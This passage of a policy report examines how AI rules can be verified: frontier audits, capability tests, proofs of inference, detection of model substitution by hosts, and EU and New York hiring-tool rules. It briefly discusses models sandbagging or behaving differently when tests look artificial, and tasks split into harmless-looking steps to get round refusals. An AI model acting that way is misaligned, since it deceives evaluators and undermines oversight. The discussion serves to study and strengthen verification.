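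The cost estimates are very uncertain, but even the highest is much less than the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to create a frontier model. The harder problem is whether auditors can do the work at all. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 2 would become feasible by mid-2026, level 3 possibly by early 2027 and level 4 possibly by late 2027, the last two only if major investment began soon. The date for level 4 looks optimistic because that level depends on hardware attestation and accounting for all computation, and Harack and colleagues expected rules on computations in data centres to become verifiable only after about five years of serious effort.

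Auditors' independence gets harder to guarantee as the stakes rise. Brundage and colleagues would require waiting periods at level 2 before people move between auditors and developers, and at level 3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. People in the field already change jobs often. Of those who worked on the Carnegie study, one writer is now at Anthropic, an adviser is at OpenAI, and another writer works for the California office that receives developers' reports under SB 53.

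### Auditing the whole company

An accurate audit of one system can still lead to the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. One is that a developer has many models, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, and the auditor may see only the best-behaved one. For example, an accurate audit of OpenAI's public chatbot could have missed the internal model involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

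A new tool or a relaxed filter can make a model more dangerous after the audit, even if its weights don't change. Parts that are safe separately may also be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may still do the work if software divides the task into steps that look harmless. And if a company protects its public service well but its stored weights badly, a thief could get the model without any of the safeguards that the auditor tested.

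Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. An unexplained gap in the compute records may point to a model that the auditor has not seen. They would count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as Baker and colleagues would against a state.

Government institutes could do some of this work. Brundage and colleagues expect governments to be involved at the highest level, partly because auditors would need access to national security information. A private firm testing whether a model can help with weapons may not be allowed to know which answers are correct. But the institutes' methods are still developing. Daws (2026) reports in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that the UK's AI Security Institute published technical guidance in October on gaps that appear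 during the training and evaluation of frontier models. The institute has also worked with Anthropic on a trial of confidential computing for tests in which each side keeps its secrets from the other. According to Brundage and colleagues, the trial covered only small systems not in commercial use.

### Why a passed test is weak evidence

Much of this checking depends on testing models for dangerous capabilities, and these tests are better at showing that a capability is present than that it is absent. A model that writes working code for a cyberattack during a test clearly has that capability, but if it fails, it may lack the capability or the testers may not have found the right way to ask.

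Suppose experts think there is a 30 per cent chance that a new model has some dangerous capability. A test finds the capability 60 per cent of the time when it is there and never raises a false alarm. If p is the initial probability and d the chance of detection, the probability that a model which passes has the capability anyway is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

With these figures, the probability after a pass is 0.12 / 0.82, or about 15 per cent. That is half what it was before the test, so the pass is somewhat informative. If the test finds the capability only 20 per cent of the time, the probability after a pass is still about 26 per cent, and the experts have learned very little. In practice, nobody knows d precisely, because measuring it would require a set of models that testers already know to have the capability.

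Tests can miss dangerous capabilities. Models that reason before answering do better on many tasks when they have more time to think, so a test with a small computing budget understates what a wealthier user could get. A test with the safeguards switched on also reveals little about what the model could do if somebody stole the weights and removed the safeguards, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test versions without safeguards too.

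A model may also behave differently in tests than in use. It might do worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better because something in the test looks artificial. Asking more questions of the same kind will not correct the resulting error. Level 2 auditors would look for signs of sandbagging inside the model, but Brundage and colleagues class sandbagging among the behaviours that are hard to detect.

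An auditor can verify that a company carried out its tests honestly, so a rule that requires testing is much easier to verify than a rule that requires a model to be safe. Regulators may settle for requiring tests and treat compliance as if it showed that the model is safe.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Since so much depends on the company, the law could regulate the company itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier rules should apply to large developers based on characteristics of the company, rather than to particular models or uses. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

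Critics of compute thresholds cite OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that improved on its predecessors largely through new training methods and longer reasoning. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Critics also note that regulators would have to decide which compute to count. For instance, they would need to decide whether a failed training run counts if the developer restarts it from a saved snapshot, and whether the rules cover a model built to a more efficient design that a covered model discovered. Companies would have reason to choose whichever answer kept them under the threshold, and regulators would spend scarce staff time investigating them.

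Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to dangers that do not come from any one model. A developer may fail to protect a powerful training method from foreign spies, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. They compare AI developers to banks, where a change in internal processes can quickly make a safe product risky. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory.

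They think rules on uses would be even worse for frontier risks. Users usually cannot tell whether a model developed a tendency to deceive during training, and legislators cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. A bill in Texas would have required impact assessments for AI involved in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. On their reading, it might have covered an employer that advertised a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

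For verification, the main benefit of a spending threshold is that it makes it easier to identify which companies the rules cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten, and spending, like revenue, appears in audited accounts. These accounts do not normally separate frontier research from other AI work, so a company near the threshold could argue about which costs count. This hardly matters for the largest developers, which would be far above the threshold under any definition. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators have long experience of treating firms under common control as one, and with so few candidates the split would be easy to notice.

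Under a rule that applies to models, a developer can argue that an altered model is not a new one and needs no new report. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid this dispute by having developers report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in anything they are training, storing or running, and report big decisions in between. A verifier would still need the compute records and staff interviews of a level 2 or level 3 audit to find out whether a report left something out.

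But the duties become harder to check. A regulator can estimate FLOP, but it has no comparable measure of whether a company screens its staff properly or whether its managers listen to its safety team. The more a law focuses on the organisation, the more it depends on expert judgement and continuing access. *Frontier AI Auditing* is not independent support for this approach, since Ball and Ramakrishnan both co-wrote it.

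The approach also leaves out small developers. A firm that spends a few thousand dollars stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model would fall far below a $1 billion threshold, and no audit of the original developer would reveal what the firm had done. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for that case. Strict rules on who may possess or use such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They put more hope in making critical infrastructure resilient to attack.

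## Checking which model is running and how it is used

An application built on a hosted model sends each request to a data centre and gets text back. An audit of the model helps the application's customers only if the host runs the version that passed. To save money, the host could substitute a smaller model or store the weights at lower precision (quantization). It could also switch off a filter. The text alone rarely reveals any of these changes.

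Hosts also make honest mistakes. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *DiFR* that a bug in Anthropic's service degraded its answers for weeks before anyone noticed, and that some companies serving the open-weight model Kimi K2 scored only 61 to 72 per cent on a rough measure of how closely its tool use matched a reference version. Honest hosts therefore have their own reasons to want a check. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the research organisation FAR.AI of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, proving which version is running is feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

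### Plans, transcripts and proofs

Suppose a regulator approves one version of a model on two conditions. A filter must screen every request, and only vetted security firms may use the model to search for software vulnerabilities. Harack and colleagues describe three records that would help verify compliance.

An inference plan is the host's declaration of what it will run. It can include the hash of the model's weights, the identity of the chips, the permitted topics and the limits for each category of customer. It should be precise enough for a program to check actual use against it. The plan can be shorter when the rule is simpler. For example, if the rule is that only tested models may run, the host has to declare little more than the model's hash and the list of chips.

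An inference transcript is the record of one exchange. The minimal version holds the model's hash, the input, the output and some metadata.

A proof of inference is evidence that the declared model produced a given output from a given input. It doesn't show that the customer was entitled to the answer or that the host has handed over all its transcripts. Devices that record everything crossing the data centre's boundary can be used to check whether any transcripts are missing.

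The verifier can check before, during or after use. Before use, it can confirm that the chips accept only approved code, or keep them locked until somebody has approved the plan. These checks catch the wrong model, but they happen before anyone knows what customers will ask. Only a check during use can stop a harmful answer from reaching the customer, but it has to be fast and it puts the verifier's secret tests on the host's machines.

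Checks after use can be much more thorough, but they come after any harm has happened. As with training records, the host commits to all its transcripts before the verifier picks a random sample. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that checking 3,200 records gives a 96 per cent chance of exposing a host that misreports one in a thousand. States checking each other might even agree to wait, because recent records could reveal what an army or ministry is working on. In the example, the regulator would probably want to check the model and filter before use and sample the transcripts later.

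### What each kind of proof costs

Attestation, the chip's signed statement of what it has loaded, adds little computing overhead. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements on an H100 in which confidential computing reduced throughput by 15.4 per cent with one request at a time and 2.9 per cent with 64 at once. Anthropic has described a design for confidential inference in which a small, isolated loader accepts only programs that the company's build server has signed, after several engineers have reviewed the code. A regulator who relied on such a loader would still have to check what the company chooses to sign.

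According to FAR.AI's account, current confidential computing is also typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes, and offers limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Physical attacks matter here because the host has the machines in its own building.

Re-computation means running the request again on a machine the verifier trusts. The second run often doesn't reproduce the output exactly because of rounding. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, one model gave 80 different answers to the same input in 1,000 runs, even though the software always chose the most likely next token.

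Their own method tolerates such differences. A model gives every possible next token a score. The software then adds random noise, multiplied by a setting called temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. If the host and the verifier generate the noise from the same starting number, or seed, only small numerical differences should make them pick different tokens. For each token, the verifier calculates

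d = (s_v + T × g_v) − (s_h + T × g_h)

Here s is the score from the verifier's copy of the model, g is the noise and T is the temperature. The subscript v marks the token the verifier would have picked, and h the token the host returned. The value of d is zero if the two tokens are the same, small if they were nearly tied, and large if the host's token was a poor choice for this model. The verifier averages d over many tokens and compares the result with the average for honest hosts.

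Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each set-up. Over 98 per cent of tokens matched when the host was honest. Within 300 tokens, the test detected weights cut to 4 bits, with a score above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Lower precision in the model's stored memory of the conversation was harder to detect, typically requiring 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

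The method is weaker when honest hosts use different chips, because the alarm threshold has to allow for all of them. For the largest of the three models, the basic test then could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the declared 1.0. Another way of combining the scores restored good performance.

Re-computation also takes fairly little computing power. The verifier can process a finished answer in one pass, often at three to five times as many tokens per second as when the model wrote it. Re-running 1 per cent of all traffic would therefore take roughly 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of the host's compute. But the verifier needs the weights, the seed and the full prompt, including any hidden instructions. For a closed model, that means using the kind of neutral or isolated facility proposed for checking training.

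With a cryptographic proof, the verifier needs neither the weights nor a trusted chip, but the host has far more work to do. It must express the whole calculation as equations between whole numbers, commit to the intermediate values and prove that all the equations hold. Operations such as rounding become look-ups in a table, which the host must also prove. For a text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion weights, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counts about 600 billion committed values and 700 billion look-ups.

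Solberg's system proves a 4,096-token exchange with that model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics card. That is 50 times as long as running the same exchange on the whole-number version of the model, and about 90 times as long as running it with ordinary serving software. Per weight and per token, the system is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, the 2024 system behind the 803-second figure given earlier. Each proof costs 6.4 cents at rental prices, so 3,200 sampled proofs would cost about $205. A host could therefore afford to prove a sample of exchanges even if proving all of them was impractical.

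However, each of Solberg's proofs reveals a little about the model, and about 20,000 of them would leak closed weights. A verifier who demanded 3,200 at a time would reach that number in the seventh round. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which keeps the weights hidden and has handled a model with 400 billion of them. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an efficient server needs to read in the same text. Solberg adds that each proof covers at most 1,024 tokens and by default checks only one token of the answer.

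Both systems produce proofs about a whole-number version of the model, which doesn't behave exactly like the original. In Solberg's test, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3 per cent of positions. The proof therefore applies to the model customers are using only if the host serves them the whole-number version.

Song tries to avoid this by proving random samples of the calculation that the host actually ran, within a tolerance for rounding. At the default settings, however, a host could skip almost half the computation behind every answer and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth raises the number of samples per answer from 315 to 2,073. Song's full proof, with 153 samples, took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks even less of the calculation. The host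 commits to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals the values along one path through the network, while zkLLM needs 388 seconds to prove everything for the same model. Checking one path gives much weaker evidence than checking all of them.

### Testing a host from outside

A customer who cannot inspect the host's systems can still compare the host's answers with those of the genuine model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of doing this against hosts that quantize the model, substitute another at random or evade benchmark tests. They found these practices hard to detect and considered trusted hardware as a possible solution.

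One common method is to send the same prompts to both services many times and test whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit of this kind, which found that a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the reference weights. Honest hosts also choose their own settings and hidden instructions, so a deviation doesn't prove fraud.

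A host can also substitute another model for only some requests. Song reports that comparison tests fail when the host does this for 20 per cent of requests or fewer. Substituting one answer in ten shifts the overall mix of answers only a tenth as much as substituting all of them, so a test that compares averages needs roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect the shift. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore looks for individual answers that would be very unusual for the claimed model. Occasional substitution produces a few such answers, whereas an honest change of settings tends to shift all the answers together. The company reports that this method detects low rates of substitution with few requests and keeps false alarms under control.

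Other tests identify a model by the choices it tends to make. Models asked for a random number or a coin flip have favourite answers, and *One Token Is Enough* uses the distribution of these one-token replies as a fingerprint. For models that operate software, *AgentProv* (2026) offers equivalent tools, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and records how often the model picks each. The test then measures how much the suspect model's choices differ from the genuine model's, and rejects the match if a difference that large would rarely occur by chance. In a comparison of methods, it distinguished every pair of different models and raised no false alarms on identical ones. The open-weight models in the study were small, with at most 14 billion weights.

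These tests have already been useful against resellers, who sell access to other companies' models. The audit in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that what one reseller sold as GPT-5 differed statistically from OpenAI's official service on two benchmarks. The paper also warns that passing a test does not prove that a service is honest. A host that recognises the test questions can send those to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one.

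A regulator can compare a reseller's answers with those of the official service, but if the developer itself is under suspicion, there may be no genuine version to compare with. The regulator would need to save a large set of the approved model's answers during its evaluation and ask the same questions again later. Even then, a mismatch would justify demanding the records but would not prove a breach.

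### What a host can check for the regulator

A host that answers requests sees the account, the payment and the text of each exchange. It can therefore verify customers' identities, keep logs and run misuse filters, much as a bank checks its customers on the state's behalf. Harack and colleagues list rules such a host could apply, including bans on certain topics, caps on each customer's computation and limits on who may make sensitive requests. A company that only rents out servers sees much less, and it can't read the requests at all if its tenant uses confidential computing.

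The regulator then has to check the host. It can use attestation to confirm that the filter's code is in place, and sampled transcripts to confirm that the filter ran. It can also open ordinary accounts and send forbidden requests, or apply for restricted access with false papers. These tests are cheap and need no special access, and a filter that misses many of the forbidden requests is clearly inadequate.

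These checks reduce privacy. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the host has to keep the data behind every hash for as long as the agreement requires, including what people tell their medical chatbots. A host that deletes a conversation at a customer's request can no longer answer a challenge about it, and a dishonest host could use such requests as cover for destroying evidence. Short checking periods would help, because the verifier could draw its sample each week and let the host delete the rest. Harack and colleagues also suggest hardware that sends the only copy of an exchange to a record encrypted by both parties, so that neither can read it alone.

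More surveillance doesn't solve the context problem described earlier, in which a security tester and a criminal send the same request. Suppose 1,000 customers send a model the same request to find flaws in a program, and ten of them are criminals. A filter that checks only the text must treat all the requests alike, so it either blocks 990 legitimate users or lets ten criminals through.

Identity checks improve these odds. Harack and colleagues propose separate inference plans for different categories of customer, who would log in by ordinary means. A developer can also restrict access to a whole model, as Anthropic did in early 2026 when it withheld Mythos from the public because of the risk of cyberattacks. But the regulator is then verifying that the host admitted the right people, which is easier than verifying what they did. An approved firm may have a dishonest employee, and a criminal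 may buy or steal an account. If customers buy access through a reseller, the host knows only the reseller. A careful criminal can also divide a task among several hosts so that none sees enough to be suspicious.

### When the weights are somewhere else

The checks described so far depend on requests passing through a host that somebody can inspect, which is no longer the case once a developer publishes the weights or a thief copies them. Rinberg describes how Anthropic has made theft harder by limiting how much data can leave its systems. This works because weights are much larger than the text a model produces. A one-terabyte model is as large as about 250 million replies of 1,000 tokens each.

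Nobody can recall weights once they have spread, and using them takes modest equipment. At 4 bits each, 32 billion weights fill 16 gigabytes, which fits on a single high-end gaming card. The 400-billion-weight model used to test FlashProve would fill about 200 gigabytes, or three graphics cards of the kind Solberg used. Fine-tuning away the safeguards takes more equipment, but the eight chips running for a week in the earlier example are far too few for satellites or power records to detect. Harack and colleagues consider fine-tuning nearly impossible to govern fully if weights have spread widely.

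One partial remedy is for developers to keep every copy of a model in a few guarded places, but this works only for models that haven't been released. Another is to make models that are very hard to fine-tune. Researchers have had some success with this, but it's unclear whether such models can withstand a skilled attacker. Blocking fine-tuning would also stop users from repairing faults they find, and evaluators from using it to bring out a model's hidden capabilities.

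Inspected data centres could also refuse any model whose hash is not on an approved list. The list has to cover approved models rather than banned ones, because changing a single weight gives a banned model a new hash. But every legitimate user who fine-tunes an open model would then have to register the result. The check could stop someone from running a million copies of a forbidden model, though not from running it on a few GPUs at home. It would therefore be valuable if the danger depends on scale, but would do almost nothing if one good answer about a pathogen is enough to cause the harm.

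### Which downstream rules the data centre can support

The table compares what a verifier can establish when a model runs in an inspected data centre and when someone has a private copy. The middle column assumes that the methods above work as intended, but they do not yet do so for the largest models.

| Rule | Inspected data centre | Private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Run only the version that passed its tests | Yes, through attestation, re-runs or proofs | Only by examining the machine |
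| Screen every request with an approved filter | Yes, though not that the filter catches everything | No; the user can remove it |
| Do not fine-tune away the safeguards | Yes, while all copies stay in controlled places | No |
| Reserve a dangerous function for approved customers | Partly; the host knows the account but not always the person | No |
| Do not use the answers for a forbidden purpose | Only if the text reveals the purpose | No |

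Checks at the data centre can therefore verify compliance with rules about the model and the software around it, but mostly not with rules about people and purposes. These checks no longer cover a firm's application if the firm moves it to an open-weight model on its own machines. A regulator could prevent this by requiring certain applications to use an approved host, but a hospital that runs its own model to keep patient records in the building would then have to send them to someone else.

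## Checking civilian applications

A data centre's logs can show which model scored a job applicant, but not whether the employer rejected the applicant because of the score. Regulators of applications therefore rely mainly on the maker's paperwork, tests of the product and complaints from the people it affects. European authorities have regulated toys, lifts and medical equipment this way for decades, and the EU's AI Act extends the method to software that ranks job applicants or rates borrowers.

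### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The Act treats a system as high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list that includes hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. AI in medical devices and similar products is also high-risk if the product needs outside approval under existing EU law. The provider, here the firm that sells the system under its own name, must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The system's accuracy must be "appropriate". The deployer, such as the employer or bank that uses the system, has lighter duties, which include following the instructions and keeping the system's logs for at least six months.

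Before sale, the provider arranges a conformity assessment, which checks the system against these requirements. For hiring and credit tools, the provider does this itself, and no outsider has to examine the tool. The provider reviews its own documents and quality controls, signs a declaration that the system complies and enters the system in an EU database. For many medical devices and some biometric systems, such as face recognition, a notified body does the assessment. This is usually a private testing company approved by a national authority, and the manufacturer chooses and pays it.

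After a system is sold, national market surveillance authorities take over the checks. They can demand the documentation and training data, test the system and order it off the market. They can get the source code only if documents and tests have proved insufficient. Anyone who thinks a system breaks the Act can complain to them. Providers will have to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them.

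Two other checks come from the study of discrimination. A bias audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. In a matched-input test, the tester submits pairs of applications to the tool that differ in only one detail, such as the applicant's first name.

| Check | What somebody observes | What rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Only what the provider chooses to examine | The provider's honesty and competence |
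| Third-party assessment | Documents, quality controls and sometimes the product | That later copies and updates match what the assessor examined |
| Registration | The provider's own description of the system | That every provider registers, and describes the purpose truthfully |
| Bias audit | Selection rates in the data supplied | That the data are complete and reflect how the employer uses the tool |
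| Matched inputs | Whether one changed detail alters the result | That the employer uses the same version and settings |
| Market surveillance | Whatever the authority requests about the products it picks | All the products it does not pick |
| Complaints and incident reports | Harms that somebody noticed and reported | That people notice and report most harms |

Self-assessment by itself is nearly worthless as verification, but like any declaration it can be tested, because an inspector can later compare the signed file with the product. Firms that register a system as exempt must also write down their reasons, and an authority could easily request a random sample of these files.

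### Why the rules are late

These high-risk duties do not yet bind makers of hiring tools. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation attributes the delay to missing technical standards and to member states that were late in setting up their national authorities, which were due by August 2025.

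Inspectors need the standards because they cannot test whether accuracy is "appropriate" without an agreed way to measure it. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is also presumed to comply. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. It covers how a provider organises its work, so inspectors still lack most of what they would need to test a product.

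In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the Omnibus changes more cosmetic than real and says that the EU has mainly gained time. The delay alone does not make the authorities competent, but it is useful if they hire people who can test software in the meantime.

The Omnibus also complicates inspections. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the rules start, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. An inspector checking a hiring tool in 2029 may therefore have to establish when the first unit was sold and what each update since then has changed. This is even harder when the tool runs on a hosted model, because that model can change while the tool's own code stays the same.

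Notified bodies already approved under product laws may assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026, until late January 2028. The rules for AI in products start about six months later, so these bodies will need a new designation by then to do the assessments when they become compulsory. The regulation includes a single application procedure intended to speed up designation.

The Commission's AI Office and national authorities split responsibility for supervision. The AI Office normally supervises a system if one company or corporate group built both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI as the provider. If a Dutch firm built an identical tool on the same model, a Dutch authority would supervise that firm. Employers who buy either tool remain under national supervision.

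### New York's hiring law

New York City has tried one of these checks for over three years. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers who use an "automated employment decision tool" to have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

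If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies have generally regarded a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, although this is a rule of thumb and not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply with the law.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices in October and November 2023. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list mostly of firms that had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching as a job applicant would. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit. The sample leans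 towards professional jobs. The students also did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

The study could not show whether the other 95 per cent were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether it is covered. If no audit can be found, the employer may not use such a tool, may give its scores little weight, may have posted the audit somewhere hard to find, or may be in breach. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers wrote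 to them, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Access to an employer's internal records would help a great deal and could often settle the question. If the people it interviewed were nearly always the ones the software had ranked highest, the employer would struggle to argue that the scores had little influence on its decisions. This evidence would not be conclusive, because a recruiter might have independently chosen the same people, but it would be far better than a search of the careers page.

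Employers also have reasons not to publish bad results. A violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports the students found were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

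### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53 per cent of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This result is less favourable than the earlier one, but the two are not directly comparable because this one counts audits, each of which contains many ratios.

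Missing data make even the good ratios hard to rely on. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and the auditors left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has a known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x further applicants are of unknown group, then the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere between

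s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

The extremes come from assuming that all the unknown applicants belong to this group and that the tool either rejected or selected them all. If 50 applicants of unknown sex are added to the 100 women in the example, 40 of whom were selected, the women's selection rate could range from 27 to 60 per cent. Their impact ratio could then range from 0.53 to 1.2 if the men's rate stays at 50 per cent. On this assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is extreme, 70 per cent of the ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants are distributed among the groups like the known ones, the share falls to 28 per cent.

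The law also allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which helps because larger samples make it easier to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose a tool selects 10 per cent of men and 8 per cent of women. With 5,000 applicants of each sex, the difference is about 3.5 times what chance would typically produce. With 100 of each, the difference is ten people against eight, which could easily be chance. But employers set different cut-off scores, so readers may learn little from a pooled audit about the employer that publishes it, and they often could not tell how much of the data came from that employer. About a sixth of the reports used test data instead of real applicants. In one of these audits, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function, so the results had no clear connection to how the tool treats people.

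The city's rules permitted some of this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they let the auditor decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### How the city enforced it

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The auditors interviewed officials, read their procedures and called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the test calls never reached the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to send the complaint to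 the employer accused of breaking the law. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

The agency reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence and the data used. Even if only half of these were real, the agency missed most of them despite having reviewed the audits. It had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

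All 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have published audits. Both reviews therefore checked whether employers' declarations were correct, but neither could show how many employers had failed to publish a required audit.

The agency told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt write that it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined the two that would have been most useful for completeness, which were to research why it received so few complaints and to set up procedures for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Sources disagree about whether the law allows the agency to act without a complaint. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gives it no proactive investigatory powers, while the Comptroller's audit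 found that it could act proactively but rarely did.

Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a note to the law firm's clients, reports that the agency has a new commissioner with subpoena powers, more staff and money, and a new research and analytics division. The agency's priorities include algorithmic decision-making. The law had some effect even before anybody enforced it. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had stopped using such tools. It is unknown whether that made hiring fairer, because no law requires bias audits of human recruiters.

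Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that, since January, Illinois has required employers to give notice of AI in employment decisions and has banned its discriminatory use. A rejected applicant there can dispute the outcome itself, while the New York law leaves such disputes to other legislation. But the applicant still has to suspect that software was involved, and the employer may fail to send the notice.

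### Testing with matched inputs

A regulator that doubts an employer's data can produce its own. Researchers have long sent employers pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, and the method works even better on screening software, which can process thousands of CVs in an afternoon. Suppose a tester submits 1,000 pairs, each with a male name on one CV and a female name on the other. The software treats both CVs the same in 900 pairs, and favours the male name in 65 of the other 100. If sex made no difference, it would be expected to favour the male name in 50 of those 100, give or take five, and a split as uneven as 65 to 35 would occur by chance only about once in 300 tests.

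Such a test gives good evidence only about the effect of the name. A tool that marks down career breaks would treat both CVs in each pair alike but could still reject more women, because more women take career breaks. A bias audit with good data would detect the higher rejection rate but not its cause. The tester also needs the version and cut-off score that the employer uses. The demonstration copy on the vendor's website may behave differently, and the tests for model substitution described earlier could help to show whether it does.

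The same approach suits one of the few EU rules on applications that are already in force. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system is intended for something else, the ban still applies when such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. A tester can check whether the result is reproducible by trying to generate such images. Whether the precautions were adequate is a matter of judgement, as with frontier developers' safeguards. The Omnibus also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Testing for this could itself be a crime, so the Omnibus makes clear that the ban does not prevent compliance testing.

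### Medical devices and approval before sale

Medicine is the main civilian field in which an outsider examines AI before it can be sold. In the EU, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs a certificate from a notified body under medical device law. The notified body reviews the clinical evidence and audits the manufacturer's quality controls, then returns for regular audits, some unannounced. From August 2028, the AI Act's requirements will also apply. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where those requirements can be relaxed because device law already gives equivalent protection.

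In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI. Most went through a procedure in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a new clinical trial. FDA reviewers see test results and documents that a New York auditor of a hiring tool would not get, but they cannot tell how the device will perform in a hospital with different scanners, older patients or overworked staff.

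Updates complicate any system of approval before sale, because a certificate describes the product on one date. The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes, along with the tests each change must pass. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This seems a sensible compromise for software, but it moves part of the checking back to the manufacturer, which runs the tests and keeps the records.

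Approval can also miss fraud. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone while a German notified body certified its quality controls. The inspectors announced their visits, and the company hid the evidence. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. Software errors can be harder to notice than ruptured implants. If software misses a tumour on a scan, the patient may not learn of the tumour until a year later, and the hospital may never connect the late diagnosis with the software, so incident reports will understate such errors.

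### How food, cars and taxes are policed

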